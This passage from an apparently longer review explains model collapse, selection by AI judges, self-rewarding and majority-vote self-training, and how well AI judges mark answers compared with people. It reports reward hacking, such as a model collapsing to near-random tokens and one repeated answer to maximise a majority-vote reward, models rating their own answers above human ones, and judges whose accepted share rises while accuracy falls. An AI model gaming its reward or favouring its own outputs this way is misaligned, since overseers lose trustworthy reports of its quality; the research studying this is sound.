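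Researchers disagree about whether error that rises and then levels off counts as collapse. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had gone up, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered it evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues find similar shifts in definition within an earlier version of the work by Shumailov and colleagues. That version defines collapse by the loss of tails and the blurring of groups, but its Gaussian theorem also concerns the average distance from the original distribution. This distance grows without limit because the mean drifts, and it would do so whatever happened to the tails. In the language-model experiment, perplexity rose at first and then settled between 12.5% and 50% above the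 first model's level. By several of the eight definitions, those models had not collapsed.

This dispute matters because the reassuring results about accumulating data concern average error. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no result that connects how data accumulate to the other kinds of loss. A fact found in one text in 1,000 barely affects an average over all texts, so a model could forget thousands of such facts with little change in its score.

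They forecast that developers who keep real data will avoid a catastrophic rise in average error, but that models will lose some rare material. They consider it unclear how much will be lost and how quickly. Some of that material concerns small groups of people, who would bear more of the harm than an average suggests.

### Losing variety by choosing the best

In the experiments so far, each model trains on whatever its predecessor produced. AI feedback adds selection by a judge. Selection can improve quality, but it also removes variety, and would do so even if every dataset were infinitely large.

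Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, start from the way people use image generators. A user typically gets four pictures, chooses one, and posts it where later models may train on it. The researchers assume that each of K candidates has a reward r and that the chance of choosing candidate x is proportional to e^r(x), an extension of the formula for pairs that reward models use. If K is very large, the next model's distribution is

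p_next(x) = p(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r under p)

Suppose a model gives short and long answers equally often, and short ones get a reward that is higher by one. After one round of selection, 73% of the answers are short, rising to 88% after two rounds, 95% after three and 99.3% after five. With only two candidates to choose from, the first round would give 62%, so the shift is slower but in the same direction. The long answers may have been good, but they become rarer because each model trains on a set from which the judge has already removed some of them.

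Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r, where r is an output's reward, rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The improvement therefore depends on variation in reward among the outputs, and selection gradually removes that variation. If each model fits its data perfectly, the series converges on the highest-reward outputs the first model could produce. Selection can make a model's rare best answers common, but in this theory it cannot produce a better answer than the first model could give.

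The researchers tested this with CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, they generated 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500. When they rewarded resemblance to an aeroplane, the model ended up producing only aeroplanes. In another version, they rewarded a classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the proportions became steadily more uneven. A judge that slightly prefers a certain style could narrow a language model's output in the same way, even if nobody chose that style.

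Real data again helped. With two real pictures for every selected one, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose before levelling off. But *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that adding a limited amount of real data is not enough of a defence when someone deliberately manipulates the selection.

In this theory, with very many candidates, t rounds of selection produce the same distribution as RLHF with a penalty of weight 1/t for moving away from the starting model. The usual penalty in RLHF and RLAIF therefore has a similar effect to the real pictures. Weakening the penalty is like adding rounds of selection, which increases reward and reduces variety.

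The judge can also affect whether human writing stays in the training data. Yang, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Model Autophagy Analysis to Explicate Self-consumption within Human-AI Interactions*, had six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, score answers written by people and by the models themselves. The models tended to overrate their own answers and underrate the human ones. If developers had used them to filter a dataset of human and AI text, much of the discarded text would probably have been the human writing that slows collapse. These models are several generations old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

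### From grammar to facts

Average error does not show what disappears first. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tracked particular features of language through ten generations of models. Its predictions came from experiments in which people learn an invented language, and each learner's version is taught to the next. The language usually becomes more regular as it is passed on.

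The experiments used LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Each generation produced 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original pretrained model on them. Because every generation started from the same weights, any decline had to come from the passages.

After ten generations of LLaMA-2, each trained on the last one's output, the rarest quarter of 50 sentence constructions kept 32% of its original variety, measured as entropy, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on the context of a conversation, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for purely grammatical ones.

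One measure improved at first: how consistently the models used similar sentence structures for similar meanings. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over the first three generations and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so an experiment that stopped after three generations would have found an improvement on this measure.

Guo and colleagues also compared ways of filtering the passages. Keeping a random 70% made almost no difference to the final score, which was 0.33. Keeping the best 70%, as judged by a larger model for coherence and informativeness, held it at 0.48. They suggest that the same principle explains why Constitutional AI works when plain self-training fails. But they did not test Constitutional AI, and their filter gave the 7-billion-parameter models an outside signal, because a 13-billion-parameter model scored their passages.

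These are measurements of grammar, but one of them comes close to a test of factual memory. A learner can't work out from the rules of English that the past tense of "wring" is "wrung" and has to come across it, as with the year the bridge opened. By the tenth generation, irregular verb forms had declined by 42.7%. Rare forms disappeared first, with "wringed" replacing "wrung" by the third generation, while the very common "went" survived. Filtering for quality reduced the decline to 15.3%.

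Each generation started from the same pretrained model, which had presumably seen "wrung" many times. Even so, a modest amount of training on regularised text stopped it from using what it had learned. The knowledge may still have been in the weights, as with the glasses in the pictures of faces, but the next generation learned only from the output.

By analogy, facts that a model can deduce should be the safest, and isolated facts that are rarely mentioned, such as the side effects of an obscure drug or the result of a local election, should be the most likely to be lost. A filter that looks for coherence would probably protect facts less well than it protected verbs, because a plausible wrong date is harder to spot than an irregular verb with a regular past tense.

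Some researchers have a wider concern, "knowledge collapse", which *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) defines as a continuous narrowing of ideas. Recent theoretical work expects it to follow from model collapse and to cause problems for society at large. It could happen without any increase in false statements, so a test that measures only accuracy would miss it. For example, if every model gives the same three explanations of an event, all three may be correct while a fourth stops being mentioned.

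### Which conditions resemble real training

The experiments with the worst results replace all the data in every generation, and no major developer is known to train that way. Schaeffer and colleagues consider it realistic to assume that computing power and the amount and quality of pretraining data are increasing, and that synthetic text is accumulating beside human text, although the human share is falling. Meta's training data, for example, grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama model to 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third.

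In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) reviewed what developers have disclosed about the Llama, GPT and Phi models. Developers typically reuse part of their earlier data and add newly collected web pages, but training on everything is impractical. Vu and colleagues conclude that in the most realistic setup, data accumulate and each model trains on a sample. The evidence comes mostly from earlier models, because developers have published much less about their training data since 2023.

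Accumulating data protects rare facts less well when each model trains on only a sample of it. Suppose the year the bridge opened appears in one in 1,000 of the original texts and in none of the synthetic ones. After nine synthetic batches of the same size are added, it appears in one text in 10,000, and a sample of 1,000 will miss it about 90% of the time. A later sample can still include the fact because the original texts remain in the collection, which would be impossible if developers had replaced them. Developers can improve the odds by giving trusted human sources extra weight. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, test loss in this setup appears to stabilise, though at the time of their review nobody had proved that it must.

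Models also learn from text on the web that other companies' models wrote. Vu and colleagues cite an estimate that AI systems write up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora. In their theory and experiments, models that trained on each other's output became more alike, but they also picked up concepts missing from their own data, because another developer's private data had shaped that output. Another model's output can thus be an outside signal for a single model, but not for all the models together, because their combined knowledge still comes from the data that each began with.

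A single round of AI feedback, as in Constitutional AI, is more like the selection that Ferbach and colleagues describe than a long series of copies. The immediate risk is that the model gives fewer kinds of answer than it could, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this. The losses caused by repeated copying become more likely when developers train each new model on the previous one's answers without returning to human sources.

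Keeping old human text is not enough, because the world changes. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes collapse as imperfect copying combined with copies of "a world that has moved on". People have to keep writing about what has changed, but if readers get their answers from models instead of the original pages, writers may have little reason to continue.

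## When can a model improve by judging its own answers?

A language model often gives different answers when asked the same question several times. If it can pick the right ones more often than chance, choosing among its answers improves accuracy, and training on the chosen answers builds the improvement into its weights. Ferbach and colleagues' theory of selection implies that this process cannot produce a better answer than the original model could give. But a model's best answers may be much better than its usual ones, so it may improve a lot before reaching that limit.

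### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the possible gain as the generation-verification gap. Let J(f) be the average score of a model f, which is simply its accuracy when every answer is right or wrong. A judge g scores each answer, and a rule w turns the scores into weights, for example 1 for scores above a threshold and 0 for the rest. Multiplying the probability of each answer by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, gives a filtered distribution f[w(g)]. The gap is

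gap(f, g) = J(f[w(g)]) − J(f)

In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. If 40% of its answers are correct and 57% of the answers it accepts are correct, the gap is 17 percentage points.

A model that is already 99% accurate cannot have a gap of more than one point, however well it judges. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement:

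gap_rel(f, g) = [J(f[w(g)]) − J(f)] / [J_max − J(f)]

J_max is the best possible score. They calculate this for each prompt and average the results. In the example, a gain of 17 points out of a possible 60 is a relative gap of about 28%.

A positive gap requires some variety in the model's answers, because otherwise the judge has nothing to choose between. The judge's verdicts must also be related to correctness. Training then has to reproduce the filtered distribution, and any error at this step reduces the gain.

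The usual reason to expect models to judge answers better than they produce them is that checking a solution often takes less work than finding one. A person can check a completed sudoku grid in a minute or two, but solving the puzzle takes much longer. A particular model may still be bad at checking, though, even when the task is easier to check than to solve.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that a model cannot create information it lacks by judging its own answers, but they explain how it can still improve. In a process they call sharpening, training makes the model more likely to give answers to which it already assigns a high "self-reward" (r_self). The self-reward could be the model's verdict as a judge, a measure of its confidence, or the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the whole answer. A fully sharpened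 model would always return the answer with the highest self-reward.

A model may not give the answer it rates as most probable, because it writes one token at a time. Suppose an answer begins with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, the model spreads its probability evenly over six continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 10%. After B, it gives a single continuation 90%, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. Choosing the most likely token at each step produces an answer that begins with A, although the most probable complete answer begins with B.

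With thousands of tokens, there are too many complete answers to compare them all. Huang and colleagues show that finding the most probable one is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method is fast for every model and prompt, although calculating the probability of a given answer is easy. On this account, a model's latent knowledge, which its weights hold but its usual answers do not show, can consist of good answers that it would rate highly but seldom generates. Sharpening does the search during training so that the model doesn't have to repeat it for every user. Like decryption, it makes existing information more usable without adding any.

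One way to sharpen a model is to sample many answers to each prompt and fine-tune it on the one with the highest self-reward. Another is reinforcement learning with the usual penalty, of weight β, for moving away from the starting model. If the self-reward is the log-probability, the ideal result of this training is

p_new(y) ∝ p(y) × e^(r_self(y)/β) = p(y)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, this squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 100%. If three answers start at 50%, 30% and 20%, the first rises to 66%. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop that recalculates the reward with the newest model in every round. Repeating the step this way would raise the first answer to 87% after two rounds and 98% after three, whether or not it is right.

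Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks by sampling 50 answers per prompt and choosing the most probable one. This often did better than choosing the most likely token at each step, and fine-tuning on the chosen answers also improved the models they tried it on. For one small model on competition mathematics, correct answers were noticeably more probable than wrong ones, as sharpening requires.

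They also prove that fine-tuning on selected samples depends on coverage, which means the starting model must give good answers enough probability to appear among the samples. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this requirement. But it still searches for answers with a high self-reward, so it does not help where the self-reward is wrong.

### Which models and tasks have a gap

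Song and colleagues measured the gap in models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. They used base models, which are pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions, to keep later training from affecting the results. Each model wrote 128 answers to every prompt and then judged each answer once. Depending on the judging prompt, the model gave a verdict of "Correct" or "Incorrect", reasoned before giving a score, or compared answers in a knockout tournament.

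On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models showed no gap with nearly all of these methods, although they solved some problems. Among larger models, those with more pretraining compute had a larger relative gap when they reasoned before giving a score from 1 to 10. Song and colleagues suggest that the relative gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute would add about the same amount. The rate of growth differs between model families, and the absolute gap doesn't follow this trend.

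The judges were lenient, and the most common score for every model was 10 out of 10. Requiring an answer to pass several kinds of check helped, because the checks often disagreed. For Qwen-2 72B on mathematics, the individual checks gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and all of them together gave a gap of 3.65 points.

Two other tasks, the factual question set Natural Questions and four-by-four sudoku puzzles, gave very different results.

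| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy on factual questions | Gap, in points | Accuracy on sudoku | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 13.9% | 0.04 | 0.6% | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

The largest model roughly tripled its sudoku accuracy by filtering its answers, while the smaller ones gained nothing. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' pretraining text contains examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking sudokus, so only the largest model could learn to check them. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it. For factual questions, they expected filtering to help little or not at all at any model size, because the answer depends on whether the model learned the fact and there is no working to check.

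They then repeated the cycle of answering, judging and training with four Qwen-1.5 models. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it did not last longer in larger models. When the verdicts were simply "Correct" or "Incorrect", the gap disappeared within one round. Some of the apparent improvement in the first round came from the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learning to put their answers in the required format, rather than from judgement.

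Repetition also made the answers less varied. Song and colleagues counted how many questions a model got right at least once in k attempts. For small k this number rose with each round, but for large k it fell. The models became more reliable on questions they could often answer, but they stopped producing rare correct answers to some others, probably because they had not rated those answers as correct.

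### Recognising a fact and stating it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) study factual knowledge in more detail in *The Future of Facts*. They invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten paraphrases of each. They fine-tuned eight open models on these sentences. As training went on, they asked each model either to name the cure or to decide whether a proposed cure was right.

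All eight models learned to recognise the facts before they could state them. This gap usually closed with more training, though it persisted throughout in one small model. The training loss fell steadily while the gap opened and closed, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed the gap.

When the researchers moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the old ones collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. A model can therefore hold a fact that it no longer produces when asked. Guo and colleagues' models may likewise have retained the irregular verbs that disappeared from the passages they generated.

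The same gap appears in commercial models. For basketball scores from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. More reasoning effort did not meaningfully change how often it gave the right score. The gap depended on how much people had written about the subject. For recent share prices, the models could both state and recognise the right figure, and for old lottery numbers they could do neither.

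If GPT-5.4 judged its own scores at those rates, the accepted ones would be 87% correct:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.12) ≈ 0.87

This is probably far too optimistic, because the researchers chose the wrong scores for that test, whereas a model's own mistakes are ones it finds plausible. Filtering also helps with a game only if the right score appears among the model's attempts. If a model is always right about half the games and always wrong about the rest, choosing among its answers never corrects one. Song and colleagues tested this kind of choice and found almost no gain. Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied the candidates themselves and did not test self-training, so the two results are compatible. A model may recognise a fact it is shown without being able to produce it.

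Models can also struggle to recognise which answer is correct when facts change. Davidson and colleagues rewrote their training sentences to give each question a new answer. The models gave the new answers when asked directly, but as judges they still accepted the old ones too. The training sentences didn't include the fact that the old answers were now wrong, and real news often omits this as well. Commercial models had a milder form of this problem with weekly music charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten.

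### Errors the judge cannot see

Mistakes that a judge accepts become more common each time a model trains on accepted answers. Suppose a model's answers are 40% correct, 45% ordinary errors and 15% errors that look right to the judge. The judge accepts a correct answer with probability 0.8, an ordinary error with probability 0.2, and an unseen error every time. The next model reproduces the accepted answers exactly, so the new share of each kind is

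new share = old share × chance of acceptance / average chance of acceptance

In the first round, the average chance of acceptance is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.56, so the share of correct answers becomes 0.32 / 0.56, or 57%.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 57% | 60% | 57% | 52% |
| Ordinary errors | 45% | 16% | 4% | 1% | 0.2% |
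| Unseen errors | 15% | 27% | 35% | 42% | 48% |
| Answers the judge would accept | 56% | 76% | 85% | 88% | 89% |

At first, the share of ordinary errors falls by more than the share of unseen errors grows, so accuracy rises. By the third round, few ordinary errors are left. The share of correct answers then falls, because the judge rejects a fifth of them and none of the unseen errors. By the formula, accuracy rises only while the average chance of acceptance is below 0.8, the chance for a correct answer. The average is 17 points below that level at the start, 3 points below after one round and above it after two. If the process continued, accuracy would be below its starting level after seven rounds.

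The judge never gets worse in this example, and the share of answers it accepts keeps rising. Someone who saw only that share would think the model was steadily improving. Knowing to stop after the second round requires a separate measure of accuracy, such as a set of questions with known answers.

If all the wrong answers had been ordinary errors rather than unseen ones, accuracy would have risen to 73%, 91% and 98% over three rounds.

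The assumption that a judge never notices some errors is extreme, but there is evidence that a model judges less well where it answers less well. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares flawed answers that a model could correct by itself with those that it could improve only with a user's feedback. As a judge, the model preferred the improved version 87.7% of the time for the first kind and 72.2% for the second, which is still much better than chance.

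Using another company's model as the judge only partly solves the problem. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each over 90% accurate on share prices, but both got the same question wrong more than twice as often as they would have by chance.

### Self-rewarding training

The judge in the example stays the same throughout. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the judge along with the model. They argued that a reward model fitted to human preferences may be limited by how well people judge, and that it cannot improve while the language model trains because its weights are fixed.

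"Self-Rewarding Language Models" used Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, both to answer prompts and to score the answers. It paired better answers with worse ones according to these scores, then trained the model on the pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The updated model did both tasks in the next iteration. After three iterations, the model was better at judging answers and outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard for following instructions.

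This was early evidence that a judge can improve during the loop, but three iterations are too few to reveal a later decline. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a version of GPT-4 to compare answers, so a model could score higher by writing in a style that AI judges favour. Song and colleagues warn that changes in answer length during fine-tuning can also make an improvement look larger than it is.

Later researchers tried to make the model a better judge. One variant has the model evaluate its own judgements as well as its answers. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole, to improve results in mathematics, where the original method did poorly. *Mind the Gap* suggests this should help, since models judged more reliably when they reasoned through an answer than when they only gave a verdict.

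The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes self-rewarding as the first widely noticed training loop in which both the model and its reward improve. Earlier methods such as STaR also trained a model on its own reasoning, but kept only the reasoning that led to a known correct answer. The known answers served as an outside check, which a self-rewarding loop lacks.

### A majority vote as the reward

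Many mathematics problems have a short final answer, which allows a simpler judge. The model solves the same problem many times, and its most common answer serves as the label. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains models this way on test questions without their answers. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it agrees with the majority and 0 otherwise. The trained models became more accurate than the original models' majority votes, which had seemed to be the upper limit, and came close to the accuracy of models trained on the true answers.

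Part of the explanation is that a wrong label can still produce many correct rewards. Suppose the true answer is 7. The model answers 5 in 30% of its attempts, 7 in 10%, and many different numbers in the other 60%. The answer 5 wins the vote, but the scattered answers correctly receive no reward, so 60% of the rewards are right. As the model improves, its votes can improve too.

Majority voting fails when the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this from failures caused by an unrepresentative sample of attempts. More attempts make the sample more representative, but they also make the vote more likely to produce a wrong answer if that is the model's most common one. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that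 voting discards any information in the other attempts, and that the correct answer to a complex problem is often not the most frequent one.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) work out that a model rewarded for giving its majority answer ends up giving it every time, as long as the majority answer stays the same. They use the same arithmetic as Ferbach and colleagues' theory of selection, with a reward of 1 for the majority answer and 0 for any other. With β = 1, three rounds of ideal training would raise the majority answer's share from 45% to 69%, then 86%, then 94%. Actual training moves the share in the same direction, but only part of the way in each step. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how this can do harm when a false but popular answer wins a larger share of the vote in each round.

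Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested how much such a reward can improve a model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems, taking the majority answer from 32 attempts at each problem, and tested it on competition problems outside the training sets. At its best, the model was roughly twice as accurate as it was before self-training. On two of the training sets, it matched the peak accuracy of a model trained on the true answers.

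The third set, DAPO, contains about 17,400 harder problems. Accuracy rose for 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed just as the reward jumped. The model trained on true answers kept improving. The researchers found that the collapsed model's output consisted of strings of almost random tokens followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. Because the reward only measures agreement, a model can earn the maximum by giving the same answer every time, and on hard problems this was apparently easier to learn than how to solve them.

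### What ends the gains

He et al. compared five rewards that a model can calculate from its own output. One was the majority vote and the others measured confidence. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO with each, and in every case accuracy rose and then fell. Some of the failures followed directly from the formulas. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Accuracy declined most slowly with the majority vote and one other reward, but even with the most stable settings they could find, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

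They also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with one of the confidence rewards. In 22 cases, training didn't change whether the model's preferred answer was right, and only made the model more confident in it. In the other three, the preferred answer went from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. This is close to what the theory of sharpening predicts.

More surprisingly, a model trained on problems where the highest-reward answer was usually wrong began to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. Its more confident attempts at those two were usually correct, so becoming more confident in general helped. Self-training can thus improve accuracy on other problems without correcting the model's errors on the training problems.

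Improvement therefore depends heavily on how well the starting model's confidence matches its accuracy. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) reports clear gains for Qwen models. Llama3.1-8B, the weakest reasoner in the comparison, got worse from the start under every such reward. Many of the encouraging results come from Qwen models, so they may not carry over to other model families.

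A model can also run out of useful questions. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies R-Zero, a method in which one copy of a model writes problems and another solves them, with majority votes as labels. The problem-writer gets the highest reward when about half of the solver's attempts agree with the majority, because such problems should be hard but solvable. In a 15-round run with Qwen3-4B, accuracy peaked in round 4 and began to fall markedly in round 9.

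To see whether each round still offered anything new, the researchers trained a small language model on the problems and solutions from the round before. They then measured its average surprise per token, ℓ, on both rounds:

C_t = ℓ(round t) − ℓ(round t − 1)

C_t reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Four better-known measures, including the variety of outputs and rewards, gave no clear warning. Wang and colleagues propose stopping training once C_t has stayed below a tenth of its initial value for two rounds. Like epiplexity, though, C_t does not distinguish truth from error. A round of unusual and wrong solutions would also be hard for the small model to predict, so a high value doesn't show that training is still worthwhile.

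*Better, Faster* (2026) finds a similar limit on medical exam questions. Over five rounds with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, STaR and a related method improved and then declined, possibly because their training data contained too many easy questions. A method that collected harder examples kept improving, but by less each time.

Training can collapse even when the model isn't judging its own answers. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs, with a reward from an automatic grader outside the model. The share of problems it solved at the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps and was near zero by step 200. That was a single run, but scores also rose and then fell in shorter runs with several random seeds and two model sizes. Lin attributes this to continued optimisation narrowing the model to a few brittle patterns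 and overwriting more general skills. In the DAPO experiment, by contrast, the same training algorithm kept working when it had the true answers, so the majority-vote reward caused the collapse there.

Several precautions can make self-training more stable. Shafayat and colleagues took majority votes from the original model and kept those labels fixed, which gave about the same gain and made training much more stable. Using only the easiest third of the DAPO problems also delayed the collapse, and these problems could be identified by the frequency of the majority answer alone. Both Shafayat and He found that training on very small sets of problems caused no collapse. On one set of 30 problems, the model soon gave the same answer to each problem every time, so the reward provided no further training signal.

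The simplest precaution is to stop training when accuracy peaks. Shafayat and colleagues could find the peak with about 170 labelled problems, 1% of the DAPO set, because accuracy on all their tests peaked at nearly the same step. That is far fewer labels than ordinary training needs, but they have to come from outside the self-training loop.

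## Do AI judges do better or worse than people?

People usually supply the known answers used to decide when to stop self-training. A separate AI judge could replace them only if it marked answers at least as well as people do, and whether it does depends on the standard of comparison. AI judges often agree with crowd workers and experts about which answer is preferable, but they are much worse at recognising a correct answer to a question they would get wrong themselves. Human labels are also a poorer standard than researchers usually assume when making these comparisons.

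### Agreement with crowd workers and experts

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) observe in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that researchers often justify using AI judges by their high rate of agreement with people. On MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots, the judges agreed with expert raters 85% of the time. Dorner and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli in which ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers at labelling text.

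Agreement with specialists varies more. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier comparisons in which AI judges agreed closely with people on marking short answers from existing datasets. On a set of 25 questions in dietetics and mental health, however, GPT-4 agreed only moderately with professionals in those fields.

A high rate of agreement can arise by chance. If an expert and a judge each approve a random 80% of answers, they still agree on 68% of them, because both approve 64% and both reject 4%. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

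κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If the expert and the judge in this example actually agreed on 84% of answers, κ would be (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

κ also doesn't correct for human labels that may be wrong. Suppose raters choose the better of two answers 80% of the time. A judge that is always right would agree with them 80% of the time, and a judge that is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to theirs, would agree with them 74% of the time. But a judge that shares the raters' biases, such as a preference for long answers, could agree with them more often than the perfect judge does. A fair comparison between AI judges and people therefore needs questions whose correct answers are known independently.

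### Questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues had financial professionals write 160 such questions with full solutions, which took about an hour each. One is about how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written the reference solutions for these, and the researchers corrected the 15 that had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning.

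Six models each answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 answers. Three people marked each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". They could see the solution and marked an answer incorrect if any part was wrong. Even so, all three gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of the answers. The researchers discarded the 14% on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

Five of the six models then served as judges. In one test, each judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and had to pick the correct one. The experts had already marked each judge's own answers, so the researchers could separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong. The table shows the agreement (κ) between four of the judges and the experts.

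| Judge | No solution provided, judge had been right | No solution provided, judge had been wrong | Expert solution provided, judge had been right | Expert solution provided, judge had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Without a solution to consult, every judge did far worse on questions it had answered wrongly itself, and Phi-4 did no better than chance on those questions. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference, its κ on the questions it had got wrong fell from 0.30 to 0.16, presumably because it marked down answers that didn't repeat its mistake. Judges also did worse when marking a single answer than when choosing between two. On single answers, GPT-4o's κ was 0.46 for questions it had got right and 0.16 for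 those it had got wrong.

Giving a judge an expert's solution made more difference than using a stronger judge. On the questions each model had itself failed, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.63 with expert solutions, while the much more capable GPT-4o scored 0.30 without them. Krumdick and colleagues report that the small model with expert solutions could also beat the large one without them when both marked the same answers.

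The solutions helped more because they were correct than because people had written them. For questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the researchers calculated κ across all five judges with different kinds of reference. It was 0.69 with expert solutions, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers once people had confirmed them, and 0.46 with no reference. With solutions the researchers had deliberately made wrong, it was 0.21, lower than with a solution to an unrelated question. Developers can therefore let a model draft the solutions, but they still need to pay experts to check them.

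Some of the benefit may come from the design, since the experts and the judges marked from the same solutions. The judges are also from 2024 or earlier. Newer models can answer more of these questions, so they should be able to judge more of them, but people now want to ask them harder questions, which will create new gaps in what they can judge.

The result is a serious problem for the strongest claim about AI feedback. A judge in RLAIF normally has no reference solution, so it is least reliable on questions it could not have answered itself, where a new signal would be most valuable. Its labels are more reliable on questions it could have answered, but there they mainly reinforce existing knowledge.

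Reference solutions may also be less useful when there are many acceptable answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides public procurement disputes. Candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then have two hours to write a judgment on a case. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model, did well enough on the multiple-choice questions, but none reached the pass mark for the written judgment.

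The official committee and AI judges both marked the models' work, and their assessments often diverged. Karp and colleagues say the usual method is to give the judge a reference answer to compare with the candidate's. That works for an accounting figure, but two sound legal judgments may argue differently, and a poor one may resemble the reference on the surface. This was one examination with three candidates, so it's better evidence that AI judges can fail at legal marking than of how often they do.

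### Position, length and self-preference

Position bias is the easiest of the well-known judging biases to measure. Researchers show the judge the same two answers in both orders. If the verdict consistently changes with the order, the judge is responding to position. For example, if a judge picks whichever answer comes first for 20 out of 100 pairs and whichever comes second for 5, its verdict depends on position for a quarter of the pairs, and it clearly favours the first position. Lee and colleagues averaged the results from the two orders, while Krumdick and colleagues counted a changed verdict as a tie.

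Developers also try telling the judge not to be biased. For example, a prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants. The judge may not comply, so developers still need to swap the order of the answers.

Length bias is harder to isolate, because a longer answer may be better. One test is to pad an answer with material that adds nothing and see whether the judge rates it higher. Another is to estimate, from many comparisons, how much an answer's chance of winning rises with its length, and then estimate what the judge would have chosen if both answers had been equally long. This method can overcorrect if the longer answers contained more useful information.

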